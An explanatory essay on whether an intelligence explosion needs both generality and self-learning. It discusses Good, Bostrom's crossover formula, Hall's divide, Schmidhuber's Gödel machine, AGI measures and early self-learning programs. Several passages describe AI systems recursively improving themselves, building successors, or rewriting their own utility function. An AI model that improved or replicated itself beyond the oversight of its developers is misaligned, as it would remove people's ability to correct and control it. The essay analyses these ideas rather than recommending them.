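# Does an intelligence explosion need both general ability and self-learning?

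## The argument that both ingredients are needed

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised runaway process in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up the development of ever more capable AI. Researchers disagree about whether one could happen and how fast it would be. According to one argument, it would require both generality, meaning ability across many kinds of task, and self-learning, meaning the ability to improve without human teachers. A system with only one of these might become very strong or very useful, but the speed of progress would still depend on the people developing AI.

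### Good's argument and the terms that grew from it

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its descendants would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

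Good defines his machine as one that beats people at everything, which includes generality in the definition. But his inference uses only one of the machine's abilities, designing machines. The argument, as he stated it, also doesn't require a machine that learns, because each machine builds the next. A good deal of the later disagreement about what an explosion requires arises because the definition covers far more abilities than the inference uses.

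Later writers call such a loop recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement that also increases the capacity of a system or its successors to improve further. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry in the reference pages of an online forum where much of this debate took place, contrasts it with ordinary improvement, in which an agent makes gains at a steady rate. An agent that improves its ability to improve gains more from each step than from the one before. For example, reading another book adds to a student's knowledge, but learning to read faster helps the student get through every later book sooner.

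Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted take-offs by length. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for a LessWrong reading group on his book. Others speak of "hard" and "soft" take-offs, which differ only in speed, according to LessWrong's entry on the intelligence explosion.

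### How developers train and run a language model

Most of the present debate concerns large language models, programs that read and write text. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In training, the developer's software repeatedly feeds the network text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Later rounds of training use examples that people wrote or picked, as well as scored practice tasks, where the software strengthens whatever led to a high score. *The future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes the trained model as a big curve fitted to a large dataset, and attributes both the power of these models and their difficulty with novel situations to this.

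The developer then freezes the weights and puts the model to work. The model can use information in the current conversation and consult stored notes, but its weights stay the same through millions of conversations. The network improves only when the developer trains it again or trains a successor, so the improvement loop for a fixed-weight model has a built-in delay. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months and that smaller adjustments take much less.

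### Bostrom's rate of improvement and the crossover

Bostrom gave the loop a formula. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. O is optimization power, meaning all the effort put into improving the system, whoever makes it. R is recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. None of these has a unit. Benthall (2017) criticizes this in *Don't Fear the Reaper* but still finds the formula useful for spelling out intuitions. That seems about right, since we can use the formula to work out what follows from an assumption about effort and difficulty, but not to find out which assumption is true.

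Optimization power has three sources: the project that builds the system, the rest of the world, and the system itself. Early on, the system contributes next to nothing. Bostrom's crossover is the point at which its contribution overtakes the other two combined:

system's own effort > project's effort + rest of the world's effort

Past the crossover, each gain in ability also greatly increases the effort that goes into the next one. Generality matters in Bostrom's account because he requires the system's effort to dominate across all significant dimensions of improvement. A program that designs superb chips but leaves training methods, data and testing to people has passed the crossover on only one dimension.

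Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, with effort equal to its intelligence. Its ability then grows exponentially. In the second, recalcitrance falls as ability rises, so that a system twice as able is half as hard to improve. If people supply a constant effort and the system none, ability doubles every 18 months. If the system starts contributing at the crossover, where its effort equals theirs and total effort has doubled, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Extending the same equation gives about 4.7 months for the second doubling after the crossover and 2.7 for the third. Ability has grown a thousandfold just under 18 months after the crossover, and at 18 months the equation gives an infinite value. No physical system can reach that, and Bostrom expects his assumption about recalcitrance to fail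 near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

Growth is exponential in the first case, where the system does all the work, but it was also exponential in the second case before the crossover, when people did all the work. A steady doubling time is therefore weak evidence about who is driving progress, and determining whether a loop has closed requires checking who does the work.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off more likely than a slow one, but conceded that nobody yet knew the shape of the recalcitrance curve. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* were more sceptical. One agreed that a promising project would attract money and attention, but said this would fall far short of making it outweigh the rest of the world. Another doubt was whether a new human-level AI could get much smarter by reading the whole internet, as Bostrom suggested, since it might already have read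 most of it on the way to human level. Language models have since supported that doubt, because their developers trained them on web text from the start.

### Hall's divide

The formula doesn't specify what kind of program could contribute so much to its own improvement. John Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) approaches that question through earlier programs that failed to do so. AI researchers dismissed the idea that a machine could improve itself without bound as the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of learning programs had begun well and then stalled. Hall surveyed the early attempts at a general, human-like learner and found that the programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, while the general ones "learned" only when programmers wrote new material into them.

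He also gave a reason from learning theory to expect the divide. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations of its data over others. A program that assumes all relationships are straight lines can learn one from two points, but it can never learn a curve. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what can be learned. If that trade-off is strict, no usable learner can have much of both self-learning and generality.

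Hall argued that individual people get stuck in their biases, but the scientific community as a whole can try out many biases and eventually find one that fits some part of reality. He saw no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run, and he noted that advances in science and technology have historically led to further advances along an exponential trend. The scientific community is thus his example of something both general and self-taught. He contrasted it with chimpanzees, which can learn but have a clear limit on the kinds of concepts they can form, and which he thought would never build even a chimp-level AI.

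The divide is a generalisation from a few decades of programs, most of them tiny by current standards, and a single system on both sides would disprove it. Language models have at least blurred it, since they are far more general than anything Hall surveyed and nobody programs their knowledge in line by line. Yet people still do much of the teaching. *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how researchers at a leading laboratory improve a model in some niche of finance or healthcare. They find or generate large amounts of data for that field, then clean it, remove duplicates and rephrase it. For a skill such as using a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments in which the model practises repeatedly. These models are in a much better position than Hall's general programs, which depended on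 programmers, but they still depend on people to prepare their training material.

### The argument in numbered premises

The case for needing both ingredients can now take a compact form.

1. An intelligence explosion needs a loop in which each gain in AI ability speeds up the next gain.
2. Without self-learning, humans must supply each gain, and so human work sets the pace.
3. Without generality, the tasks that the system cannot do set the pace.
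4. So neither ingredient suffices alone.

No single author seems to have set out all four steps. The first is clearest in Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which restates Good's thesis and identifies its key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking power a system gains by using its thinking power to develop better hardware or algorithms. The second step most closely matches Forethought's distinction between human-driven and AI-driven progress, and the third most closely matches Bostrom's condition about all significant dimensions. It was Hall who set the two ingredients side by side. *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps, but it starts from human-level AI and so assumes generality.

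Benthall's version of the formula helps with premise 2, because it gives the system's effort and outside effort separate terms:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / k

Here b is the constant effort of outsiders, aI is the system's contribution, which grows with its intelligence, and k is a constant recalcitrance. If a is zero, intelligence grows linearly for as long as people keep working. If a is positive, however small, the system's contribution eventually exceeds theirs, once I passes b/a, and growth becomes exponential. Without self-learning, progress can still be quick if b is large or recalcitrance is falling, but the system can't speed up its own progress.

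The phrase "supply each gain" is a problem, however, because the term aI counts any useful work the system does on the next system, including research that a model with frozen weights does and hands to its developers. Such a model can therefore have a positive a. Premise 2 holds only if self-learning includes building successors, or if the human share of the work stays large enough to delay the rest.

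*Superintelligence 6* gives an example that supports premise 3, though it uses the example to explain crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff search the web too, so the company's next improvement should come sooner. But if they spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working time, they save only 0.05% of that time. The next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback loop exists but has almost no effect. If Google's products also drove its employees' cars and organised their thoughts, a 10% gain in everything might make the staff close to 10% more productive. The loop's strength depends on how much of the staff's work the product helps with.

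The same arithmetic limits how much a very capable system with gaps can speed up AI research. If it does nine-tenths of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes only ten times faster. That would be an enormous change, but it would happen only once unless the remaining tenth also shrank. Premise 3 is better read as a claim about the work left to people rather than as a claim that narrow systems are weak.

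Benthall offers the most direct challenge to premise 3. Bostrom defined superintelligence as far exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Benthall replied that the argument needs only the domains relevant to raising intelligence. The same point applies to Good, whose inference used only machine design. If building AI takes a small set of skills, a system could be narrow by ordinary standards and still do all the work without people. If it also takes chip manufacture, physical experiments and judgement about what to study next, the required range of abilities starts to look general. The premise therefore depends on what AI research requires, which no definition of generality can settle.

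Step 4 also assumes, without saying so, that human pace is more or less fixed. But people work faster with better tools, and a laboratory can hire more of them. An objector could accept premises 2 and 3 and still deny the conclusion by arguing that each generation of AI speeds up the humans in the loop enough to keep the acceleration going. The natural reply is that people still have to read, decide and sleep, so they can only speed up so much. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that could turn out to be wrong.

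### The separate claim that the two are enough

The four steps do not imply that a system with both ingredients would set off an explosion. Fire needs fuel and oxygen, but firewood in the open air does not burn by itself. The claim that the two ingredients are sufficient needs its own support, and writers who accept that both are necessary can reject it.

Hall argued that even if a human-level AI could build an AI of its own level, it would not follow that either the AI or its makers could improve themselves without limit. He expected unlimited feedback to require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so he predicted a slower take-off than others feared. Part of his reasoning now looks mistaken. He expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but language models now write a large share of the code at some of the companies that train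 them. His argument that building an equal does not imply unlimited improvement still holds, because it doesn't depend on which jobs AIs do first.

Benthall attacked sufficiency through recalcitrance. Let difficulty rise with intelligence, because a system finds the easy improvements first, and the formula becomes

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (mI + n)

As I grows, the rate approaches the constant a/m. Intelligence then grows linearly, even though the system contributes more effort every day. Benthall supported the assumption with an analysis of prediction, a skill he took to be part of any intelligence. A predictor can improve by computing more accurately, up to perfect accuracy, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can also gather better data, but that requires interacting with the outside world, not just rewriting itself. These limits are real, but they show little about how far below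 them present systems are, and an explosion that stopped at the limits could still be very large. Benthall himself said the argument from recalcitrance was not decisive.

Forethought's condition is easier to test. A loop accelerates if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles the output, because the next doubling then has more than twice as much to draw on. If the returns are lower than that, full automation brings an initial speed-up that may fade. In 2025 Forethought estimated a chance of around 50% that software improvements alone would meet this condition, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation. Full automation of AI research would already seem to include both ingredients, at least for that field, so Forethought was giving roughly even odds that the two together would be enough.

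Human science, the one example Hall could give of both ingredients together, is also ambiguous. It has accelerated over centuries, which suggests that general, self-taught inquiry builds on itself. But LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement does not count human progress as recursive, because people have accumulated knowledge while thinking with the same brains as fifty thousand years ago. An AI that could improve its own machinery would not have that constraint, but the history of science cannot show whether removing it would turn centuries of progress into months.

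### Four cases

A system can have both ingredients, only one of them, or neither, which gives four cases. The standard example of self-learning in one field is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that no amount of self-improvement would turn AlphaZero into a general agent. The predictions in the table follow from the four premises, and only the last row also depends on the claim that the two ingredients together are enough for an intelligence explosion.

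| Case | What sets the pace | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Engineers, who supply every gain | Improvement at human speed in one field; no explosion | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s |
| Self-learning only | The tasks outside the system's field | A fast climb within the field, possibly far past human level, with little effect on the making of AI; no explosion | AlphaZero |
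| Generality only | The people who prepare data and train the next version | Wide usefulness and quicker human research, but no acceleration that sustains itself | A language model with fixed weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| Both | The system's own work, along with computing power, experiments and the difficulty of further gains | An explosion becomes possible; if the two ingredients are also sufficient, it follows | No undisputed AI system; the human scientific community is the nearest case |

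## What self-learning and generality mean, and whether they can be separated

A language model with frozen weights learns nothing lasting from its conversations, but it can help write the code that trains its successor. Whether that makes it a self-learner depends on the definition, and writers on AI have at least four processes in mind: self-play, continual learning, self-modification and building successors. Generality can also mean either the range of tasks a system can do now or the range it could learn to do. The case that an intelligence explosion needs both self-learning and generality is stronger under some of these definitions than others, and under one of them the two partly overlap.

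### Improvement and recursive improvement

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that Yudkowsky distinguished recursive from ordinary improvement by whether a system improves its capacity to improve. Yampolskiy (2015) makes the same distinction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, which requires the system to get "better at getting better".

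Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels at which software can change itself. At the lowest, it alters its own code without working any better, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. At the middle level, it tunes itself against a known measure of success, and its gains become smaller and rarer once it has found the easy ones. At the highest, it repeatedly replaces its own algorithm with a fundamentally better one, and each version is better than the last at producing the next.

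A program can improve itself without reaching the highest level. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If someone applies it to its own code, the first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes it would find nothing left to change. He also excludes improvements that a system buys. A system that buys more memory gets faster, but it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory to count as a recursive improver. That exclusion is debatable, since more hardware may well help an AI system that does research find its next improvement sooner.

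### Four kinds of self-learning

Self-play starts from a game or a supply of problems, a rule that scores each attempt, and a learning algorithm. A chess program plays against a copy of itself, the rules of chess determine who won, and the algorithm adjusts the program's weights to make winning moves more probable. The opponent improves along with the program, so the practice never becomes too easy, but the learning algorithm itself doesn't change. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky calls this pattern non-recursive optimization, because one component optimizes and a different component gets better. Self-play therefore raises task performance, sometimes far past human level, but leaves the system's capacity to improve roughly where the programmers set it.

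Continual learning starts from experience that a system gathers while in use, such as a correction from a user or a failed attempt at a task. That experience then causes a lasting change, whether in the connections between neurons in a brain or in the weights of a machine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggests that a language model could have an add-on module that keeps adjusting its weights to take in new experiences. The system mostly gains knowledge and skill, so it performs tasks better. Its capacity to improve rises only if it also learns how to learn, so a machine could keep storing new facts without learning any faster.

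In self-modification, a system changes its own program. The change may affect the part that does the learning, so it can directly increase the system's capacity to improve. The purest design of this kind is the Gödel machine (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*), a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful.

The machine's initial software has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and the other is a proof searcher, which looks for mathematical proofs about the machine itself. The designer also supplies axioms, statements that the machine takes as true. They describe how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, what each action costs, which inputs count as reward, what the designer knows about the environment, and the initial software, including the proof searcher. Finally there is a utility function, a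 formula for what the machine should maximise. Schmidhuber's typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here s is the machine's current state and Env is the current state of its environment. The reward at the current step is r(t), T is the last step of the machine's lifetime, and E is the expected value given s and Env.

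The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with a candidate proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is and keep searching)

This is much stricter than checking that a new version beats the old one. An unchanged machine would keep searching, so the value of leaving the program alone includes any better rewrite it might find later. A proof that a rewrite is worth making therefore shows that the machine would gain nothing by waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms, the resources and the initial way of searching for proofs.

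A rewrite may change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may even replace the utility function, as long as the replacement scores higher under the old one. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of one routine in the proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of making the rewrite or of not making it, because it may be easy to prove that the rewrite will save more time over a long life than it takes to make. After the change, the machine finds its next rewrite sooner. It doesn't need a separate mechanism to get better at improving itself, because a proof that a rewrite is useful already accounts for its effects on all later rewrites.

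Even so, self-modification does not guarantee recursive improvement. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. There it may delete its own proof searcher, which it needs to improve itself. In a harder environment, the machine might prove that it should spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware.

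The demand for proof also limits what the machine can do. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The machine must therefore skip some useful rewrites, however much time it has, because they have no proof. A real machine would also skip rewrites whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. Engineers constantly adopt changes because they worked in tests, without proving anything, so Schmidhuber underrated people when he argued that the first limit was no worry because they can't do much either when no proof exists.

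Working self-modifying systems have taken the engineers' route. Zhang and colleagues describe language-model systems that change themselves at four layers: the prompt's instructions, a stored memory or skill library, the weights, and the code that runs the model and its tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code around its model but still relies on outside benchmarks and criteria that people designed. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all such systems at Yampolskiy's middle level. Most of the systems' gains level off quickly, and a model that revises its own reasoning without outside feedback often makes it worse. Several of these findings date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. The reliance on an outside check, however, comes from how the systems are designed, not from how strong their models are.

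Building successors takes research effort, computing power and data. The builder need not change, because it produces a new system with a new design or newly trained weights. Good's ultraintelligent machine would work this way. Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI "Recursive AI" if it can do all of AI research and development by itself and so create markedly more advanced systems.

The capacity to improve rises only if the successor is better at AI research than its builder, and being better at other things does not guarantee that. A new model could recognise images and hold conversations more skilfully than the old one and be no better at designing models. The argument for an intelligence explosion therefore has to assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next system. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit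 in his version of the argument, which Yampolskiy summarises.

There is no sharp line between a program modifying itself and building a successor. A program that has replaced all its code over many rewrites is arguably a different program, and Yampolskiy suggested avoiding this puzzle by speaking of recursive source-code improvement. In practice, the two still differ in risk, because a builder can test a successor before relying on it, while a program that rewrites itself in place may damage the part that does the rewriting. The Gödel machine's proofs are one way to remove that risk.

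### Four systems compared

The four processes give different answers for a chess program, a person, a language model and an AI laboratory.

| System | Self-play | Continual learning | Self-modification | Building successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes, in training | No | No | No |
| A person | Some | Yes | Habits and methods only | Not alone |
| A language model with fixed weights | In training only | No, apart from stored notes | Notes and surrounding code only | Part of the work |
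| An AI laboratory, staff included | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AlphaZero taught itself by self-play, but it stops learning when its training ends, so the same trick can beat it repeatedly. Deep Blue neither taught itself nor kept learning, and it was not general.

People are the standard example of continual learning. They also do some self-play, as when a mathematician sets herself a problem and checks the answer, though most of what anyone knows came from other people. They can change their habits and methods of study, but not how their neurons basically work. Nobody has built a better mind alone, and parents teach their children without redesigning the children's brains.

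The language model is harder to classify. Any self-play stops when its training ends, but the model can still rewrite its notes, its instructions and the code around it, and do research that goes into the next model. So it does almost no continual learning, but it can do part of the work of building its successor, which is the process closest to Good's argument.

A laboratory passes all four tests only because it includes its staff. Yampolskiy discusses teams of people and AI programs that design better AI. He writes that this is not really self-improvement, since the scientists themselves stay the same, but then classifies such teams as indirect recursive self-improvement. In the direct kind, the system makes all the changes itself.

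Both descriptions are reasonable, but they differ in what they count as the "self". If the self includes the laboratory's researchers, the laboratory has no outside teacher and clearly improves its own ability to improve, since each model and tool helps with the next. Self-learning depends on how much of the work the software does if the researchers are left out. The premise that people set the pace when self-learning is missing requires this second definition, because under the first every AI laboratory is already a self-learner and the premise applies to none of them.

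### What a system can do now

Generality is ambiguous in a similar way. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare a young child, who learns and adapts quickly, with an adult, who has the knowledge to do many things the child can't. Which of them counts as more intelligent depends on whether an agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or eventually. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) similarly divide definitions of AGI into those based on AI that can do tasks from the outset and those based on AI that can learn to do them.

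Hendrycks and colleagues propose a measure of AGI that belongs mainly with the definitions based on present ability. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. The tasks cover ten abilities, each worth ten points out of a hundred. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results.

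| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is another name for continual learning. The sample tasks are ordinary, such as summarising the end of a novel draft the user showed the system yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the team discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on all three parts of the test: linking things together, remembering the gist, and remembering exact wording. Hendrycks and colleagues call this inability to store memories "amnesia". Users compensate by putting long documents into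 the model's working memory, but this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

Anyone can grade these tasks by hand, which makes the method flexible, but the scores can depend on the grader's judgement. They date from October 2025 and don't cover models released since then.

The equal weights matter more to the argument, because they let high scores in other areas make up for a zero in memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information should count as generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric means, which fall sharply when one component is near zero, so high scores compensate less for low ones. For GPT-5's working memory, where the sub-scores run from 100 for text to 0 for sound, the ordinary average is 43.8 and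 the geometric mean is 1.9. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that a system could score 90 overall with a zero for memory storage and still be severely limited, and they recommend reporting the ten scores separately.

### What a system could learn

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that no list of skills, however long, can measure intelligence. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, using an ability that would have served for learning many other skills. A chess program can play well without that ability if its programmers supplied the skill directly, in which case its play reflects the programmers' intelligence.

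Chollet ranks systems by how far they can go beyond what they have encountered before. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position doesn't generalise at all. An image classifier that recognises new photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation, which means handling a wide category of tasks without further human help. People show extreme generalisation, because they can take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet uses "generality" for this last ability within the range of human experience. He uses "universality" for an ability that would extend to any task anyone could practically tackle in our universe, and he doesn't think AI should aim for it.

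His measure of intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts it as a ratio:

intelligence = speed of acquiring new skills / (experience + prior knowledge + built-in structure)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million. Under this definition, the first is more intelligent, unless its designer built most of the strategy into it. The divisor removes credit for such built-in help. More intelligence also means more generality under this definition, because a more efficient learner can acquire a broader range of skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

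Legg and Hutter offer the most ambitious formula. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from the full history of its observations, actions and rewards.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
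- E is the set of all environments whose workings a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no such program.
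- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights strongly favour simple environments. A perfect result in an environment that takes 20 bits to describe adds less than one millionth to the total. An agent could gain slightly more by collecting a thousandth of the available reward in a 10-bit environment. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, a complex environment that carries little weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards, picks the action that looks best nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random.

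Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The choice of weighting affects the ranking, since someone who gave chess most of the weight could rank Deep Blue first.

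Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want to replace the word "generality" with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They argue that people only seem general because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but it is not especially difficult to write a program that far surpasses him. They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system that must both predict how proteins fold and do laundry is unlikely to predict protein folding better than one that devotes all its resources to it.

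Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is close to Chollet's, as they acknowledge, but it measures only speed. A system that has already trained on a hundred similar games will pick up the next one quickly, and their measure, unlike Chollet's, has no divisor to correct for that head start. They also criticise rival definitions for depending on a list of tasks, but their own needs one too, because it leaves open which tasks count as useful.

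### Whether generality can exist without learning

Generality and self-learning are separate if generality means what a system can do now. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the ten-ability measure with no points for memory storage, and AlphaZero taught itself chess without becoming any more general. A system that cannot learn continually can score at most 90 on that measure, but it could still do almost anything an educated adult can do in one sitting.

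If generality means what a system could learn, then a system that cannot learn cannot be general, though one that can learn may still be narrow. This definition rules out "generality only", one of the four cases at the end of the previous section. A model that can do a thousand things but learn nothing new would have many skills without being general. Saying that an explosion needs both generality and learning would then be redundant, because generality already includes the ability to learn.

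If generality means what a system could learn, it implies some learning during use, but not self-modification or the building of successors. Legg and Hutter's agent is a fixed rule that never rewrites itself and adapts only because the history it reads keeps growing. A language model with frozen weights could in principle do the same by reading a long record of its own attempts, if its working memory were large and reliable enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also make this distinction. They include memory storage in AGI but treat Recursive AI as a separate category that may arrive before or after it.

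The other qualification is that a system might be able to learn a wide range of subjects but only with human help. Language-model training, for example, works in a great many fields provided that people gather and clean the data, so it has a wide learnable range without being self-learning. Chollet's definition excludes such a process by requiring systems to manage without further human intervention. Under a definition that omits this condition, generality and self-learning remain distinct.

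The argument is therefore clearest when generality means the range of tasks a system can do now, and self-learning means improvement that does not have to wait for people. Of the four kinds of self-learning, building successors bears most directly on whether AI can speed up AI development. Continual learning also affects how much research a system can do before someone has to retrain it.

### Whether fast learners must be narrow

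Self-learning and generality might also be hard to combine. Hall approached this by asking whether any learner is "universal", a term from the theory of computing. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Beyond that threshold, a more elaborate machine may be faster but cannot compute anything new. Hall wondered whether learning has a similar threshold, above which a program can improve itself without limit.

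He distinguished universality from speed. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same price would run the same software a thousand times as fast, so it could complete a college course in ten minutes. But if there is a limit to the concepts the software can form, extra speed only gets it to that limit sooner. A speeded-up scientist might improve itself exponentially, whereas a mind of average ability might just get a lot of work done at that speed.

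The main theoretical objection to universality is that inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner, speeds up learning but narrows what can be learned. Strong assumptions also make a learner likely to settle on a mediocre solution, while learners with weak assumptions cannot handle sizeable problems. Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument from the No Free Lunch theorem that no single learning method works best on every problem. They add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks has almost no energy for each task.

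The theorem proves less than this suggests, because it treats every possible problem alike, including the vast majority that have no pattern. The problems people care about do have patterns. Chollet makes a similar point when he distinguishes universality across tasks that are practical in our universe from universality across "any task at all", which is what the theorem concerns. A learner can have the first without the second.

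Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method with a very weak bias that will find any regularity in a sequence. It predicts how the sequence will continue by giving more weight to shorter programs that could have produced it. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall still took it as a hint, though not a proof, because he saw no barrier to ever better approximations. It does show that weak assumptions make learning slower without limiting what can be learned.

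Hall's best counterexample was again the scientific community, with its many competing biases. Unlike its members, it is not limited to one memory or one lifetime, and it has reached ideas far from anything evolution prepared people for, such as the theory of computation. He therefore concluded that anyone who can build one human-level AI can build a community of them, and that the community would be universal even if no member was.

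This answers the claim that general learners are impossible, but it partly supports the claim about speed, because science gets its range from many narrow learners working for a long time, most of them wrong about something. AI might shorten that time by running many copies quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some designs already combine specialists within one system by sending each task to a different subset of a model's parameters. They regard this as a concession to specialisation, but it could equally count as a way of building a general system from narrow parts.

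Goldfeder and colleagues disagree with two well-known critics over the same question of limits in principle and in practice. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk answered the claim that people are specialised by arguing that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so real people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, but the practical limits matter more for an intelligence explosion, because a loop that needs unlimited time would not be one. But Benthall's point about generality also applies to learning. The loop needs only the learning that AI research requires, which people manage with the brains they have. The ability to learn anything computable becomes necessary only if later improvements depend on ideas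 that a more limited learner could never form.

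## Self-learning without generality

Since the 1970s, several programs have taught themselves within a single field, and some became far better at it than any person. Hall judged that two early ones, AM and Eurisko, came closer than anything else of their time to the self-improvement AI researchers wanted. AlphaGo Zero later got much further in Go with a simpler method. None of them set off an intelligence explosion, though they stopped for different reasons.

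### AM and Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM in the mid-1970s to explore elementary mathematics. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, explains that AM defined concepts, collected examples and proposed conjectures, but proved nothing. It was guided by about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb that recommend an action when some condition holds.

AM started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, each stored as a form with 25 slots for details such as its definition and examples. It kept a list of tasks with reasons for doing each one, and ran the heuristics relevant to the highest-rated task. A heuristic could fill in a slot, create a new concept or add a task to the list.

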